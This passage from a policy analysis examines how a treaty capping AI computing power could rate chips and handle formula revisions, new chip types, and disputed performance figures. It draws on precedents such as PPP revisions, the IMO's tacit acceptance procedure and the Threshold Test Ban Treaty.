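Even if negotiators agreed on the weights in a rating formula, they would probably want to change them later as AI work shifted between training and inference. By then each party would own many chips bought under the old formula. A new formula would change how much those chips count, and the parties would have to agree on how to handle the change.

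### Two parties under one cap

Suppose Party A has 1 million chips, each rated 1.0 for arithmetic and 1.0 for memory bandwidth. Party B has 2 million chips, each rated 0.5 for arithmetic and 1.0 for bandwidth. (Party B's chips compare with Party A's roughly as Huawei's Ascend 950DT compares with an H100.) The treaty counts only arithmetic and caps each party at 1.2 million units. Both hold 1 million units, so both have room for 200,000 more units.

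The parties then decide that bandwidth should count too, and adopt a new formula:

rating = √(arithmetic × bandwidth)

A's chips still count as 1.0 each. B's go from 0.5 to 0.707, which raises its total to 1.41 million units, 214,000 over the cap, even though B has bought no new chips. To comply, B would have to give up about 303,000 chips, or 15% of what it owns.

A change of metric could shift the totals for real chips by at least as much. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed an index for Epoch AI that covers memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents work with very long inputs. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on the results, the world's stock of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year when measured by this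 index and 2.6-fold when measured by 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, made up 73% of the total by the index and 50% by arithmetic.

If a treaty switched from 8-bit arithmetic to this index and kept the world total the same, Blackwell chips would count for 46% more than before and all other chips, on average, for 46% less. This switch would hurt the owner of the newest Nvidia chips, whereas the one in the example hurts the owner of the chips with weaker arithmetic. The index is only an estimate, and when Epoch checked it on an AI model called Kimi K3, the throughput of Nvidia's GB300 (the rack version of the B300) was about half what the index predicted.

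### How China's economy shrank and grew on paper

Economists have already revised a politically sensitive exchange rate in this way. They often compare two countries' output using purchasing power parities (PPPs), which are exchange rates based on what money buys in each country. The International Comparison Program collects the necessary prices every few years, and economists extrapolate from the latest round until the next one.

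When the World Bank adopted the results of the 2005 round, its figure for China's 2005 output per head fell about 40%, from $6,757 to $4,088. In *Who Shrunk China?*, Feenstra, Ma and colleagues (2012) estimated that China's real output per head, relative to America's, was 50% higher than the Bank's figure, partly because the Program had relied on urban prices, which they thought were higher than rural ones.

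The 2011 round moved the figure for China's economy back up, from 43% of the size of America's in the 2005 round to 87%, according to PRI (2014). Much of the rise was real growth. ChinaFile's *Will China's Economy Be #1 by Dec. 31?* (2014) puts the revision at 20%, so without it the 2011 figure would have been roughly 73%. Deaton and Aten wrote in a VoxEU column that "no one stopped being poor", although the same round roughly halved measured global poverty.

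Deaton and Aten (2017), in *Trying to Understand the PPPs in ICP 2011*, mention that the European Union uses PPPs to redistribute resources. But China didn't have to close factories when its measured economy grew, whereas Party B would have to give up chips. If Party B destroyed them and a later revision went the other way, as it did for China, it couldn't get them back.

According to PRI, the Program acknowledged a 15% margin of error in the 2011 figures. With the same margin, a party that reported 1.1 million units might hold anywhere from 940,000 to 1.27 million, so nobody could be certain whether it was under the cap.

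### Four remedies compared

The parties could respond to the new formula in at least four ways. The table shows how many more chips of its current type each party could add under each response.

| Remedy | A's cap (units) | A's room (chips) | B's cap (units) | B's room (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before the change* | 1.2 million | 200,000 | 1.2 million | 400,000 |
| New ratings for future chips only | 1.2 million | 200,000 | 1.2 million | 283,000 |
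| Re-rate everything, same cap | 1.2 million | 200,000 | 1.2 million | none (303,000 too many) |
| Re-rate everything, raise both caps by a common factor | 1.45 million | 449,000 | 1.45 million | 49,000 |
| Re-rate everything, raise each cap by its holder's own factor | 1.2 million | 200,000 | 1.70 million | 400,000 |

### New ratings for future chips only

Under the first remedy, each of B's 2 million chips still counts as 0.5 units for as long as B owns it. B benefits most, because 414,000 of the units it holds under the new measure don't count. This rule is similar to the Kyoto Protocol's rule for revised rates.

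The parties would probably discuss the new formula for months before it applied, and this remedy would encourage both to buy underrated chips in the meantime. B could buy 400,000 more of the type it already has, which would put it exactly at its cap by the old count and at 1.70 million units by the new one. A could also buy 400,000 of these chips.

Counting only arithmetic underrates some real chips even more than it does B's. *Собственный ИИ-ускоритель Amazon Trainium3 обошёл Nvidia по экономике генерации токенов* (2026) reports a SemiAnalysis comparison in which Amazon's Trainium3 has about 17% of the GB300's FP4 speed and about 60% of its memory bandwidth. If a treaty counted only FP4 arithmetic, a party could replace each GB300 with nearly six Trainium3s and have 3.5 times the bandwidth. Each Trainium3 would count as 0.17 of a GB300 by arithmetic and 0.32 by the square-root formula.

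Buyers might want such chips anyway. SemiAnalysis puts the total cost of owning a Trainium3 at about 30% of a GB300's, so each unit of bandwidth costs about half as much, though the Trainium3 can be slower at processing prompts. It would therefore be hard to prove that a government had bought them because it expected a revision. The parties could reduce the incentive to buy early by giving the old ratings only to chips installed before anyone formally proposed the new formula.

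### How long the old ratings would last

Inspectors would have to use both sets of ratings until all the old chips were gone. There is disagreement about how long that would take.

Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last very large model known to have been trained on it. For five designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. For a wider set of notable models, some chips remained in use for up to 6.5 years. These figures cover only training, and a chip too slow to train a leading model may still run models for users years later.

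The industry and its critics disagree about how long AI chips last. South China Morning Post (2025) reported that before the AI boom, cloud companies typically assumed a working life of about six years. A SpaceDaily article quotes critics who think two or three years is realistic, while Nvidia defends four to six. The article also cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%. At that rate, more than half of a party's chips would still work after six years. Goedecke points to the Summit supercomputer, which ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024, and found no evidence that its operators had to replace them all. Six years seems sensible for planning. If the parties revised their ratings every two years, inspectors might then have to work with four sets of ratings at once.

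Operators probably retire most chips because newer ones are cheaper to run. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that an H100 becomes nearly worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than the market pays for the inference it produces. If a cap made computing power scarce, the price of inference would rise and old chips would be worth running for longer. B would also want to keep its old chips because each counts as 0.5, while an identical replacement would count as 0.707. Parties would replace overrated chips early and keep underrated ones for as long as they worked, so the old ratings would become less accurate, on average, for the chips that were left.

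Without a cap, the rating of already installed chips would soon matter little. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's installed capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, today's chips would make up 30% of the total in a year and 9% in two. But a binding cap would stop that growth, so old chips would make up a large share of the total until their owners replaced them.

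The obvious fix is to make the old ratings expire. If they expired after four years and B's chips failed at Meta's rate, about 1.37 million of the chips would still be working. They would count as 970,000 units at the new rating. That is under the cap, but B would have had to leave room for them when it bought newer chips.

### Re-rating everything under the old cap

The second and simplest remedy is to give every chip its new rating and keep the cap at 1.2 million. A gains no room, but its rival has to shrink by 15%.

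Buying underrated chips before a rating change would be pointless, because they would lose their advantage the day it took effect. Parties would prefer chips whose ratings were likely to stay the same or fall. For example, the rating of a chip with 1.0 for arithmetic and 0.5 for bandwidth would fall from 1.0 to 0.707. Parties would also leave part of their allowance unused in case of a revision. To stay within its cap after this revision, B would have had to hold no more than 849,000 units under the old formula, about 29% below the cap.

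The parties would need the old ratings only during a grace period while B got back under the cap. B might not have to scrap any working chips. If it stopped replacing failed chips, it would be under the cap in a little less than two years at Meta's 9% annual failure rate. Goedecke mentions an online comment about an academic cluster that lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years. That is weak evidence, but at that rate B would need more than four years.

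B could also switch off the surplus chips and leave them in a monitored facility. The notes on If Anyone Builds It already describe inspectors verifying that chips are powered off. B could turn the chips back on if a later revision lowered their rating, but also if B left the treaty.

The main problem is getting B to agree, since only B would lose by the change.

### Raising the caps

The third remedy is meant to keep the overall limit as tight as before. The two parties' combined holdings count as 2.0 million units under the old formula and 2.41 million under the new one, so each party's cap is multiplied by the ratio, about 1.21, and rises to 1.45 million. The parties still use 83% of their combined allowance.

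A can now add about 449,000 chips, more than twice as many as before, while B can add about 49,000 instead of 400,000. If both had been at their caps when the formula changed, B would still have exceeded its cap by about 250,000 units, because a common factor protects only a party whose chips are close to the average.

Each party would therefore want its own total to rise by less than the average. If B exchanged 400,000 of its chips for 200,000 of A's type before the count, its total under the old formula would stay the same, but its room under the new formula would roughly double, from 34,000 units to 67,000. The parties would need both sets of ratings for only one day, to calculate the factor.

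The fourth remedy uses a separate factor for each party. A's total didn't change, so its cap stays at 1.2 million. B's total rose by 41%, so its cap rises by the same percentage, to 1.70 million. Each party can then add as many chips of its present type as it could before. This is the fairest result on the day of the change.

B gains later, when it replaces its chips. It could eventually hold 1.70 million chips of A's type, while A could hold only 1.2 million. Under the original treaty, both could have held 1.2 million, and A would surely notice this difference before it signed.

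The fourth remedy also creates the strongest incentive to buy underrated chips, because a party would keep the higher cap after giving them up. If A swapped its million chips for 2 million of B's type just before the count, its cap would also rise to 1.70 million, and it could then swap back. A party that held only Trainium3s could raise its cap by 88%. To prevent this, the parties could calculate the factors from records made before anyone proposed the formula.

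They could also attach the extra allowance to particular chips, though the MIRI draft does not include this proposal. B would get an extra 0.207 units for each of its 2 million existing chips and lose those 0.207 units whenever it destroyed or sold one. This would have the same effect as letting B's old chips keep their old ratings, but every chip of a given type would have one rating, and the other party could see how much of B's total was exempt.

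### Should better software raise a rating?

If the treaty rates chips by measured speed, better software will make an installed stock count for more, just as a new formula can. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025), in *InferenceMAX™*, observe that new hardware brings a jump in performance each year, while software improves every day. Nutanix quotes an analyst, Steve McDowell, who found that GB300 systems had become 2.77 times as fast per chip on a reasoning test in the six months since their debut, almost entirely because of software. DataCentreNews UK reports Nvidia's claim of an improvement of up to five times in four months on the GB200, though only for work that needs very quick responses. AI agents now help to tune this software, according to Hardwareluxx, so the improvements may continue.

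Suppose the treaty still counts only arithmetic, but measures it on a standard task, and B's software improves while the reference chip's doesn't. A 20% speedup would raise B's total from 1.0 to 1.2 million units, exactly at the cap. A 2.77-fold speedup would raise it to 2.77 million, and B would have to give up 57% of its chips.

The argument for counting these gains is that the treaty is meant to limit what parties can do. Two million chips that each do 2.77 times as much work are as useful and as dangerous as about 5.5 million that haven't improved. If ratings never rose, a government could also hold back its best software until inspectors had rated a chip and then release it.

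The argument against re-rating installed chips is that governments couldn't plan. B would have bought its chips legally and then had to scrap more than half of them because its engineers had improved its software. It would have a strong motive to keep its best software secret. If inspectors tested chips with published software, a company that shared its code would raise its own government's total. Gains from software also vary a great deal between tasks, so one test may exaggerate the improvement in others.

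The case against continuous re-rating seems stronger if the treaty penalizes parties for exceeding a cap. But ignoring software gains altogether would be unfair to a party whose rival's chips were tested too early. One possible compromise would be to retest each chip type once its software had matured, perhaps after 18 months, and then fix the rating unless the parties changed the formula. When software speeds up *all* chips by about the same factor, the exchange rates between them are still right, but the cap becomes too loose. The parties could then negotiate a lower cap, which would affect everyone equally.

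### What the register has to contain

All of the remedies require the parties to know which chips each of them has. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party would submit a register of its covered clusters within 120 days of the agreement entering into force and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, the connections between them, and serial numbers or other unique identifiers "where available".

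Type and quantity are enough to re-rate all installed chips, as long as the type is specific enough to distinguish a B300 in a server from one in a rack. The register should also list chips rather than treaty units, because if B had reported only a total of 1 million units, nobody could recalculate it under a new formula. The draft's requirement to list connections would be useful if the parties later wanted link speed to affect the rating.

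Separate ratings for old and new chips would require a serial number for every chip, since an inspector can't otherwise tell a B chip that counts as 0.5 from an identical one that counts as 0.707. They would also require an installation date, which the draft's list leaves out. With updates every 90 days, a party could install chips just after a rating change and claim they had arrived just before it. The draft's rule on transfers would help, because it requires 14 days' notice and approval before anyone moves an AI chip. The parties could also take a special inventory on the day of the change.

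Under the draft, broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. If 9% of B's chips failed in a year, those 180,000 chips would still count for 127,000 units at the new rating until then. B's plan to get under the cap by waiting would therefore depend on how fast the body certifies destruction. The draft also bans salvaging or reselling parts without permission, which should make it harder to rebuild an old chip around its serial number and keep the lower rating.

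The register would leave out clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, so a re-rating would change which clusters are exempt. If one treaty unit equals one H100, and leaving aside the draft's memory limit, B would have to add every site with 23 to 32 of its chips to the register after the change, and it might not know where they all were. The draft gives parties 120 days for their first register but sets no period for adding sites that a later revision brings in, so B would have to find them by its next update, at most 90 days away.

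## How quickly must a new chip be rated?

A party can register a chip that has no rating yet, but nobody can say how much of the cap it uses. This hardly matters if ratings take a few weeks, but if they take years, unrated chips could make up most of the world's computing power. The time available to rate a chip depends on how often makers release new chips and how fast buyers install them.

### The release calendar

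The table lists chips that recently came into use and chips their makers have scheduled. The 2025 dates are the first quarters in which Epoch AI estimates any sales.

| Date | Chips |
|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | Nvidia B300 (Blackwell Ultra), AMD MI350X |
| July–September 2025 | AMD MI355X, Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) |
| August–October 2026 | Nvidia Rubin |
| September 2026 | Huawei Ascend 950, as a cloud service in China |
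| January–March 2027 | Huawei Ascend 960DT, Nvidia Rubin CPX (an analyst's forecast) |
| July–September 2027 | Huawei Ascend 960PR |
| 2027 or 2028 | Nvidia Rubin Ultra |
| 2028 | Huawei Ascend 970, Nvidia Feynman |
| 2029 | Huawei Ascend 980 |

The later dates are uncertain. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, reported that Nvidia said its roadmap was intact, but also reported a rumour that the racks for Rubin Ultra would slip from 2027 to 2028. Huawei's 960DT, by contrast, is now due three quarters earlier than the company first planned, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*.

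Epoch estimates that six new chip types from Nvidia, AMD and Google went on sale in the year to September 2025. The parties would have had to rate a new chip about every two months, even without counting any from Huawei or Amazon.

### When the clock starts

The possible starting dates can be months apart, as they were for Nvidia's Rubin. Nvidia introduced it in January 2026. By July, racks were running at several cloud companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket*. Epoch AI notes, however, that Nvidia booked no Rubin sales in the quarter that ended that month. The first production shipments brought in nearly $20 billion in the next quarter, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). That was about 18% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

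When a chip is announced, it is too early to fix its rating, because the figures can still change. In 2025 Huawei gave the 960PR an FP4 speed of 4,000 TFLOP/s, and a year later it doubled the figure to 8,000. This raised the chip's highest TPP from 16,000 to 32,000, or from one H100's worth to two, before anyone could buy it. Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX with 128 gigabytes of graphics memory. According to Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026), the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo now expects it to have 288 gigabytes of a much faster kind, which would probably require a new chip design.

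The first working samples are a better trigger for a notice that a new type exists. But other governments can't see them, and the samples may run at different speeds from the chips that customers receive.

Volume shipment is the latest defensible date. Nvidia sold about 215,000 B300s in the chip's first quarter, or roughly 2,400 a day, so a rating process that began only then would start well behind. Outsiders may also struggle to establish that date. Huawei said in September 2026 that its Ascend 950 systems were in large-scale commercial use. Tom's Hardware noted that Huawei hadn't elaborated on the claim, and that the system Huawei showed in July had 1,024 accelerators, compared with an announced maximum of 8,192. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives start dates of 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere, but Huawei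 can rent out chips through a cloud service without selling any.

Even for Nvidia, the date of volume shipment is debatable. *後黃仁勳時代 GPU平台推進出現雜音 輝達VR傳延後放量牽動台鏈*, a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, relays industry talk that a memory shortage has pushed Rubin's real volume production into the first half of 2027. A treaty would do better to count deliveries. It could, for example, define volume shipment as the day when data centres, including the maker's own, have received 1,000 chips of that type. At their average rates in the first quarter of sales, Nvidia's B300 would have passed that mark in half a day and AMD's MI350X in about three weeks.

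### What a delay costs

Suppose the world's total capacity doubles every T months and everything that buyers add is of an unrated type. If the total starts at 1, it reaches 2^(L/T) after L months, and the rated chips still make up only 1 of that. So

unrated share = 1 − 2^(−L/T).

If T is 12 months, a 6-month delay leaves 29% of capacity unrated, a 12-month delay leaves 50%, and a 48-month delay leaves 94%.

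Capacity has been growing faster than that. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, T is about 8.7 months, and the unrated share rises to 38% after 6 months and 62% after 12. Growth may be slowing, since Epoch AI estimated that total capacity had tripled in 2025. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that rate holds, total capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin.

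The next table applies the 2.6-fold rate to the delays in earlier cases.

| What governments did | Time taken | Unrated share after that time |
|---|---|---|
| Moved export controls to APP, from US proposal to US rule | 12 months | 62% |
| Adjusted a value under the Montreal Protocol, at the fastest | about 12 months | 62% |
| Agreed on how to dismantle missile launchers | 13 months | 64% |
| Defined a test "in an ABM mode" | about 45 months | 97% |
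| Replaced CTP, from the GAO's criticism to the new rule | 64 months | 99% |
| Made new warming potentials mandatory | at least 72 months | over 99% |

These shares are upper limits, because buyers don't switch to a new type all at once. Epoch estimates that the B200 made up 27% of the computing power sold in its first quarter and 48% in its second, and that the B300 made up 18% and then 35%.

Epoch's sales figures allow a more realistic estimate. If every new type had taken six months to rate, unrated types would have made up about 13% of all capacity at the end of September 2025. If rating had taken a year, they would have made up about 37%. The formula gives 42% and 70% because it assumes that all additions were unrated. The estimates are rough because Epoch's data cover only five chip designers and count chips delivered, not chips running. A single party that bought mostly the newest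 chips could have a much higher unrated share than the world as a whole.

A year is also too slow because the parties would have finished rating the B200 just as buyers were moving on from it. The B200 first sold in the last quarter of 2024, and in the third quarter of 2025 Nvidia sold 541,000 B300s and 347,000 B200s.

A binding cap would stop this growth only if unrated chips counted towards it. If they counted at a reasonable provisional rating, a party at its cap could add new chips only by replacing old ones. If it replaced its chips steadily over a six-year working life, new types would make up at most 8% of its chips after six months and 17% after a year. A provisional rating would therefore reduce the number of chips in dispute as well as give the parties a number to use.

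It also limits the error in the total. If 37% of a party's units came from provisional ratings, and those ratings were all 20% too high, its total would be about 7% too high. That error is tolerable for a few months but not for years.

### A proposed procedure

Under the earlier proposal for new types, the maker's government gives notice of a new chip, declares its specifications and supplies samples. The steps below add deadlines and a provisional rating. The time limits are illustrative.

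1. The declaration and the samples arrive at least 90 days before volume shipment.
2. From the first delivery, the chip counts at a provisional rating, which a formula gives from the declared figures.
3. By 90 days after volume shipment, the treaty's technical body finishes its tests and proposes a rating.
4. The proposed rating becomes final 30 days later unless a party objects and gives reasons.
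5. The body corrects the rating if necessary after the single 18-month retest for better software.

A chip would then have a final rating about four months after volume shipment, unless somebody objected.

The rating formula needs to be simple enough that nobody can argue about the result. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's. Epoch calls this an imperfect proxy for real performance. This method gives the B200 and B300 the same value, and it rates a Rubin at 3.5 times a B300, although the ratio in Nvidia's own training results is about 1.6.

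A better provisional formula might start from the final rating of the maker's previous chip, which already reflects tests. The parties would multiply that rating by the larger of two ratios between the new chip and the previous one, the ratio of their highest TPPs or the ratio of their memory bandwidths. For a maker's first chip, they could start from the H100's rating. The table uses announced figures for the Huawei chips and rack figures for Nvidia's.

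| New chip | Previous chip | TPP ratio | Bandwidth ratio | Provisional rating (previous chip = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | B300 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 910C | 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | 950DT | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 960PR | 950PR | 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The formula's rating of 2.4 for Rubin is about 50% too high for training. It is only about 9% above the 2.2 that Epoch's inference index predicts, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. The formula's rating of 1.25 for the 950DT nearly matches Huawei's own inference projection but is well above its training projection. The formula overrates both chips, and it would probably overrate the 960PR badly for any work that can't use FP4.

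### Too high or too low?

Suppose a party has room for 300,000 more units under its cap, and tests will eventually give a new chip a rating of 2.0. If the provisional rating is 2.4, the party can install 125,000 chips, and another 25,000 once the final rating arrives. If the provisional rating is 1.6, it can install 187,500 chips, which will later count as 375,000 units. It will then be 75,000 units over its cap, and the parties will have to decide whether it must remove chips it installed legally.

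Like the Montreal Protocol's highest-value rule, a high provisional rating also gives the maker's government a reason to cooperate quickly. Both points are reasons to set the rating somewhat too high.

But a high provisional rating penalises new designs. If Rubin counted as 3.5 B300s, as it does by 8-bit speed, a party near its cap might keep buying B300s for months, even though Rubin does more work for the same electricity. The penalty would be largest for the maker whose chips had improved most, which in many years would be Nvidia. Washington would be unlikely to accept a large margin, so the formula should use a small one.

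A high provisional rating also gives the other party a reason to delay. Beijing could object to every proposed rating for an Nvidia chip to keep the higher provisional figure in force, and Washington could do the same with Huawei's chips. To prevent this, the tested rating should replace the provisional one after the 30 days even if a party objects, and stay in force while the parties settle the dispute. If the maker's government hasn't supplied working samples by then, the provisional rating should remain.

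### Silence as consent

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has long treated a government's silence on an amendment as consent. Its 1960 convention on safety at sea, however, required two-thirds of member governments to accept an amendment. The IMO adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none was accepted by enough governments to take effect. Most governments hadn't got round to accepting them, though they hadn't rejected them either.

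The 1974 convention reversed the default for most technical rules, so that amendments take effect unless enough governments object. After the IMO's safety committee adopts an amendment, governments normally have two years to object, though the committee can shorten this to one. The amendment fails only if more than a third of the governments object, or if governments with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. Otherwise it enters into force six months after the objection period ends. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in March 1987, the IMO adopted new safety rules in April 1988, and they took effect in October 1989.

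Eighteen months is quick for a treaty with many members but too slow for chips, so a compute treaty would need much shorter periods. Two other features of the IMO's system wouldn't suit it either. A government that objects to a maritime amendment isn't bound by it, but if China could opt out of the rating for a Huawei chip, the two sides would no longer measure compute in the same unit. The IMO's system also blocks an amendment if more than a third of members object, so in a treaty between two parties, either side could block any change alone. That veto is another reason to let the tested rating apply during a dispute.

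Tacit acceptance solves the problem of governments not replying, but Washington and Beijing would certainly reply about Rubin. It would still save time on less important chips, such as AMD's MI355X. AMD sold about 12,000 of these in the chip's first quarter, and neither government would have had much reason to fight over its rating.

### Early declaration and trade secrets

Makers would object that declaring a chip 90 days before volume shipment gives competitors an early look at it. This objection is fairly weak for the peak figures, because makers publish many of them much earlier to attract customers. Nvidia presented Rubin more than six months before its first production shipments. Huawei has published speeds, memory sizes and bandwidths for chips it doesn't expect to release until 2029, though TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 960* notes that these figures are preliminary.

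Other information is more sensitive. News of a late redesign, like the one Kuo described for the Rubin CPX, could affect customers' orders before the maker was ready to announce it. A company that designs chips for its own data centres may not want to publish anything until the chips are running. Huawei, which admits it can't meet domestic demand, might want to hide how many chips it can produce. The declaration doesn't need to include planned quantities, although the register would later show where the chips had gone.

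The parties could allow a sealed declaration, in which the maker's government sends the others a cryptographic *hash* of the specification sheet. A hash is a short code computed from the text. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from it, and if anyone altered the text, the hash would no longer match. On the day of the first delivery, the government would release the sheet and the others would check it against the hash. The figures would stay secret until then, but the maker couldn't adjust them at the last minute to get a better provisional rating.

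The other parties couldn't prepare tests for a chip whose specifications they hadn't seen. If the body still needed 180 days for testing, and those days began only at volume shipment, the final rating would arrive after seven months instead of four. The maker's government would have to accept three more months at a rating that was probably too high. For a chip with few secrets left, such as Rubin by the summer of 2026, secrecy wouldn't justify that delay, so most makers would probably declare early.

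## Can joint testing settle a disputed rating?

Even without a treaty, Americans and Chinese already disagree about how fast Huawei's chips are. In December 2025 Donald Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China. He had concluded that Huawei already offered comparable systems, according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025) relayed Bloomberg's report that White House officials had judged a Huawei system on a par with Nvidia's 72-chip NVL72 rack.

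In a letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) asked the Commerce Department for the evidence. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, accepted that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 beats the Nvidia rack on a single-server benchmark, but pointed out that the Huawei system uses more than five times as many chips.

Both descriptions fit the specifications. The 384 Ascend 910Cs in the Huawei system have a combined peak of about 300,000 TFLOP/s in FP16, and the 72 Blackwell chips have 180,000. The Huawei system is therefore two-thirds faster on paper, although each of its chips has less than a third of a Blackwell's speed. A treaty that adds up chips needs a figure for each chip, although ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that critics make too much of chip-to-chip comparisons because Huawei competes with whole systems.

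### How fast is an Ascend 910C?

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in June 2025 that the US "overstates our achievements" and put Huawei one generation behind in single-chip performance, according to China Daily. Eric Xu, a Huawei chairman, also conceded in 2026 that Ascend trails Nvidia's best chips, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

American analysts take their figures mostly from specification sheets. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire put the best American chips at about five times the TPP of Huawei's best in late 2025. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) put the newer Ascend 950 at about a seventh of a B300. Epoch AI says Huawei's real performance is probably lower than such figures suggest, because its software is less mature.

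Even specification sheets can mislead. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* gives the H200 twice the FP8 speed of Huawei's planned 960DT, but its H200 figure matches Nvidia's figure for sparse computation. Using the H200's dense speed, the two chips would be about equal.

The most widely repeated test result, that the 910C has 60% of the H100's inference performance, may be right, but nobody could use it to settle a dispute. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* attributes it to researchers at DeepSeek but gives no model, number format or method. The Standard's *New Huawei chip challenges Nvidia* traces it to a WeChat article and gives it as "up to" 60%. XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* calls the underlying reports "since-deleted". McGuire nevertheless cites the inference figure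 as evidence about training.

Huawei has published better-documented results. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports tests of the DeepSeek-R1 model on 256 of the chips. Each 910C processed 5,655 tokens (fragments of text) a second in prefill and 1,943 in decode, compared with 6,288 and 2,172 for an H100. That makes the Huawei chip about 0.9 of an H100 in both stages. But the H100 figures were published by others, and the decode tests used different batch sizes and response times.

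The same comparison includes two prefill results that DeepSeek published for Nvidia's H800, 4,026 and 7,839 tokens a second. A 910C equals 1.4 H800s by the lower result and 0.7 by the higher. Two months later, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reported 2,400 tokens a second per 910C in decode, with the work arranged differently.

| Basis of comparison | 910C (H100 = 1) |
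|---|---|
| Reported DeepSeek inference result | 0.60 |
| Peak FP16 speed | 0.79 |
| Decode, June 2025 | 0.89 |
| Prefill, June 2025 | 0.90 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.96 |
| Decode, August 2025, against the same H100 result | 1.10 |

Under a cap of one million H100-equivalents, a party could hold 1.67 million 910Cs at the lowest of these values and about 910,000 at the highest.

Americans who favoured exporting chips to China had reason to describe Huawei's chips as strong. Under a cap, Beijing would want a low rating for them and could quote Ren in support, while Washington could quote Huawei's engineers to argue for a higher one.

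### The 150-kiloton limit

The closest precedent is a dispute over the size of nuclear explosions. In July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons. Neither country ratified it until 1990, but both said they would observe the limit from 1976. The treaty's original protocol required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of some past tests for calibration, but only on ratification. Until then, the Americans had to estimate Soviet yields largely from distant seismic stations.

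They used a formula of this kind:

m = a + b × log₁₀(Y)

Here m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, b is the rise in magnitude for each tenfold increase in yield, and a depends on the site. The Americans knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada, so they could work out both constants there.

The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs more of a seismic wave than the older, colder rock beneath the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The same explosion therefore produced a higher magnitude at the Soviet site. If the difference in magnitude is d, the Nevada formula overstates the Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(d/b). With illustrative but realistic values of 0.35 for d and 0.75 for b, the factor is 2.9, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 440.

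American officials knew about the problem and subtracted a correction, so the argument was about how big the correction should be. If the true difference was 0.35 and they subtracted only 0.20, they would still overestimate yields by a factor of about 1.6, and the 150-kiloton test would look like 240 kilotons.

From 1984 the Reagan administration reported that the Soviets had probably broken the limit. Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and others argued that, with the right correction, the tests were consistent with the limit. In 1986 the CIA changed its method, which lowered its yield estimates by about 20%, according to press reports at the time. With b at 0.75, this is the same as adding only 0.07 to the correction. The administration continued to accuse the Soviets of breaking the limit.

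The administration also wanted to measure yields on site, preferably with a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the wave's speed indicates the yield. The Soviets preferred seismic measurement.

In 1988 the two governments tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists went to Nevada to measure an American explosion on 17 August, and Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The governments also exchanged the yields of five earlier tests at each site, which gave seismologists explosions of known yield to calibrate against.

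A new protocol followed in June 1990. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the yield on site and use seismic stations inside the testing country. The treaty entered into force that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test.

The experiment doesn't deserve all the credit, since relations had improved greatly by 1988. But the precedent suggests that a few joint measurements can do more than years of argument over a formula. The Semipalatinsk measurements were unusually durable because the rock there doesn't change, whereas a joint measurement of a chip would be valid only until someone wrote better software.

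### Whose software?

A test program written for Nvidia chips is a little like the Nevada formula. It may give the right answer for those chips but the wrong one for other chips.

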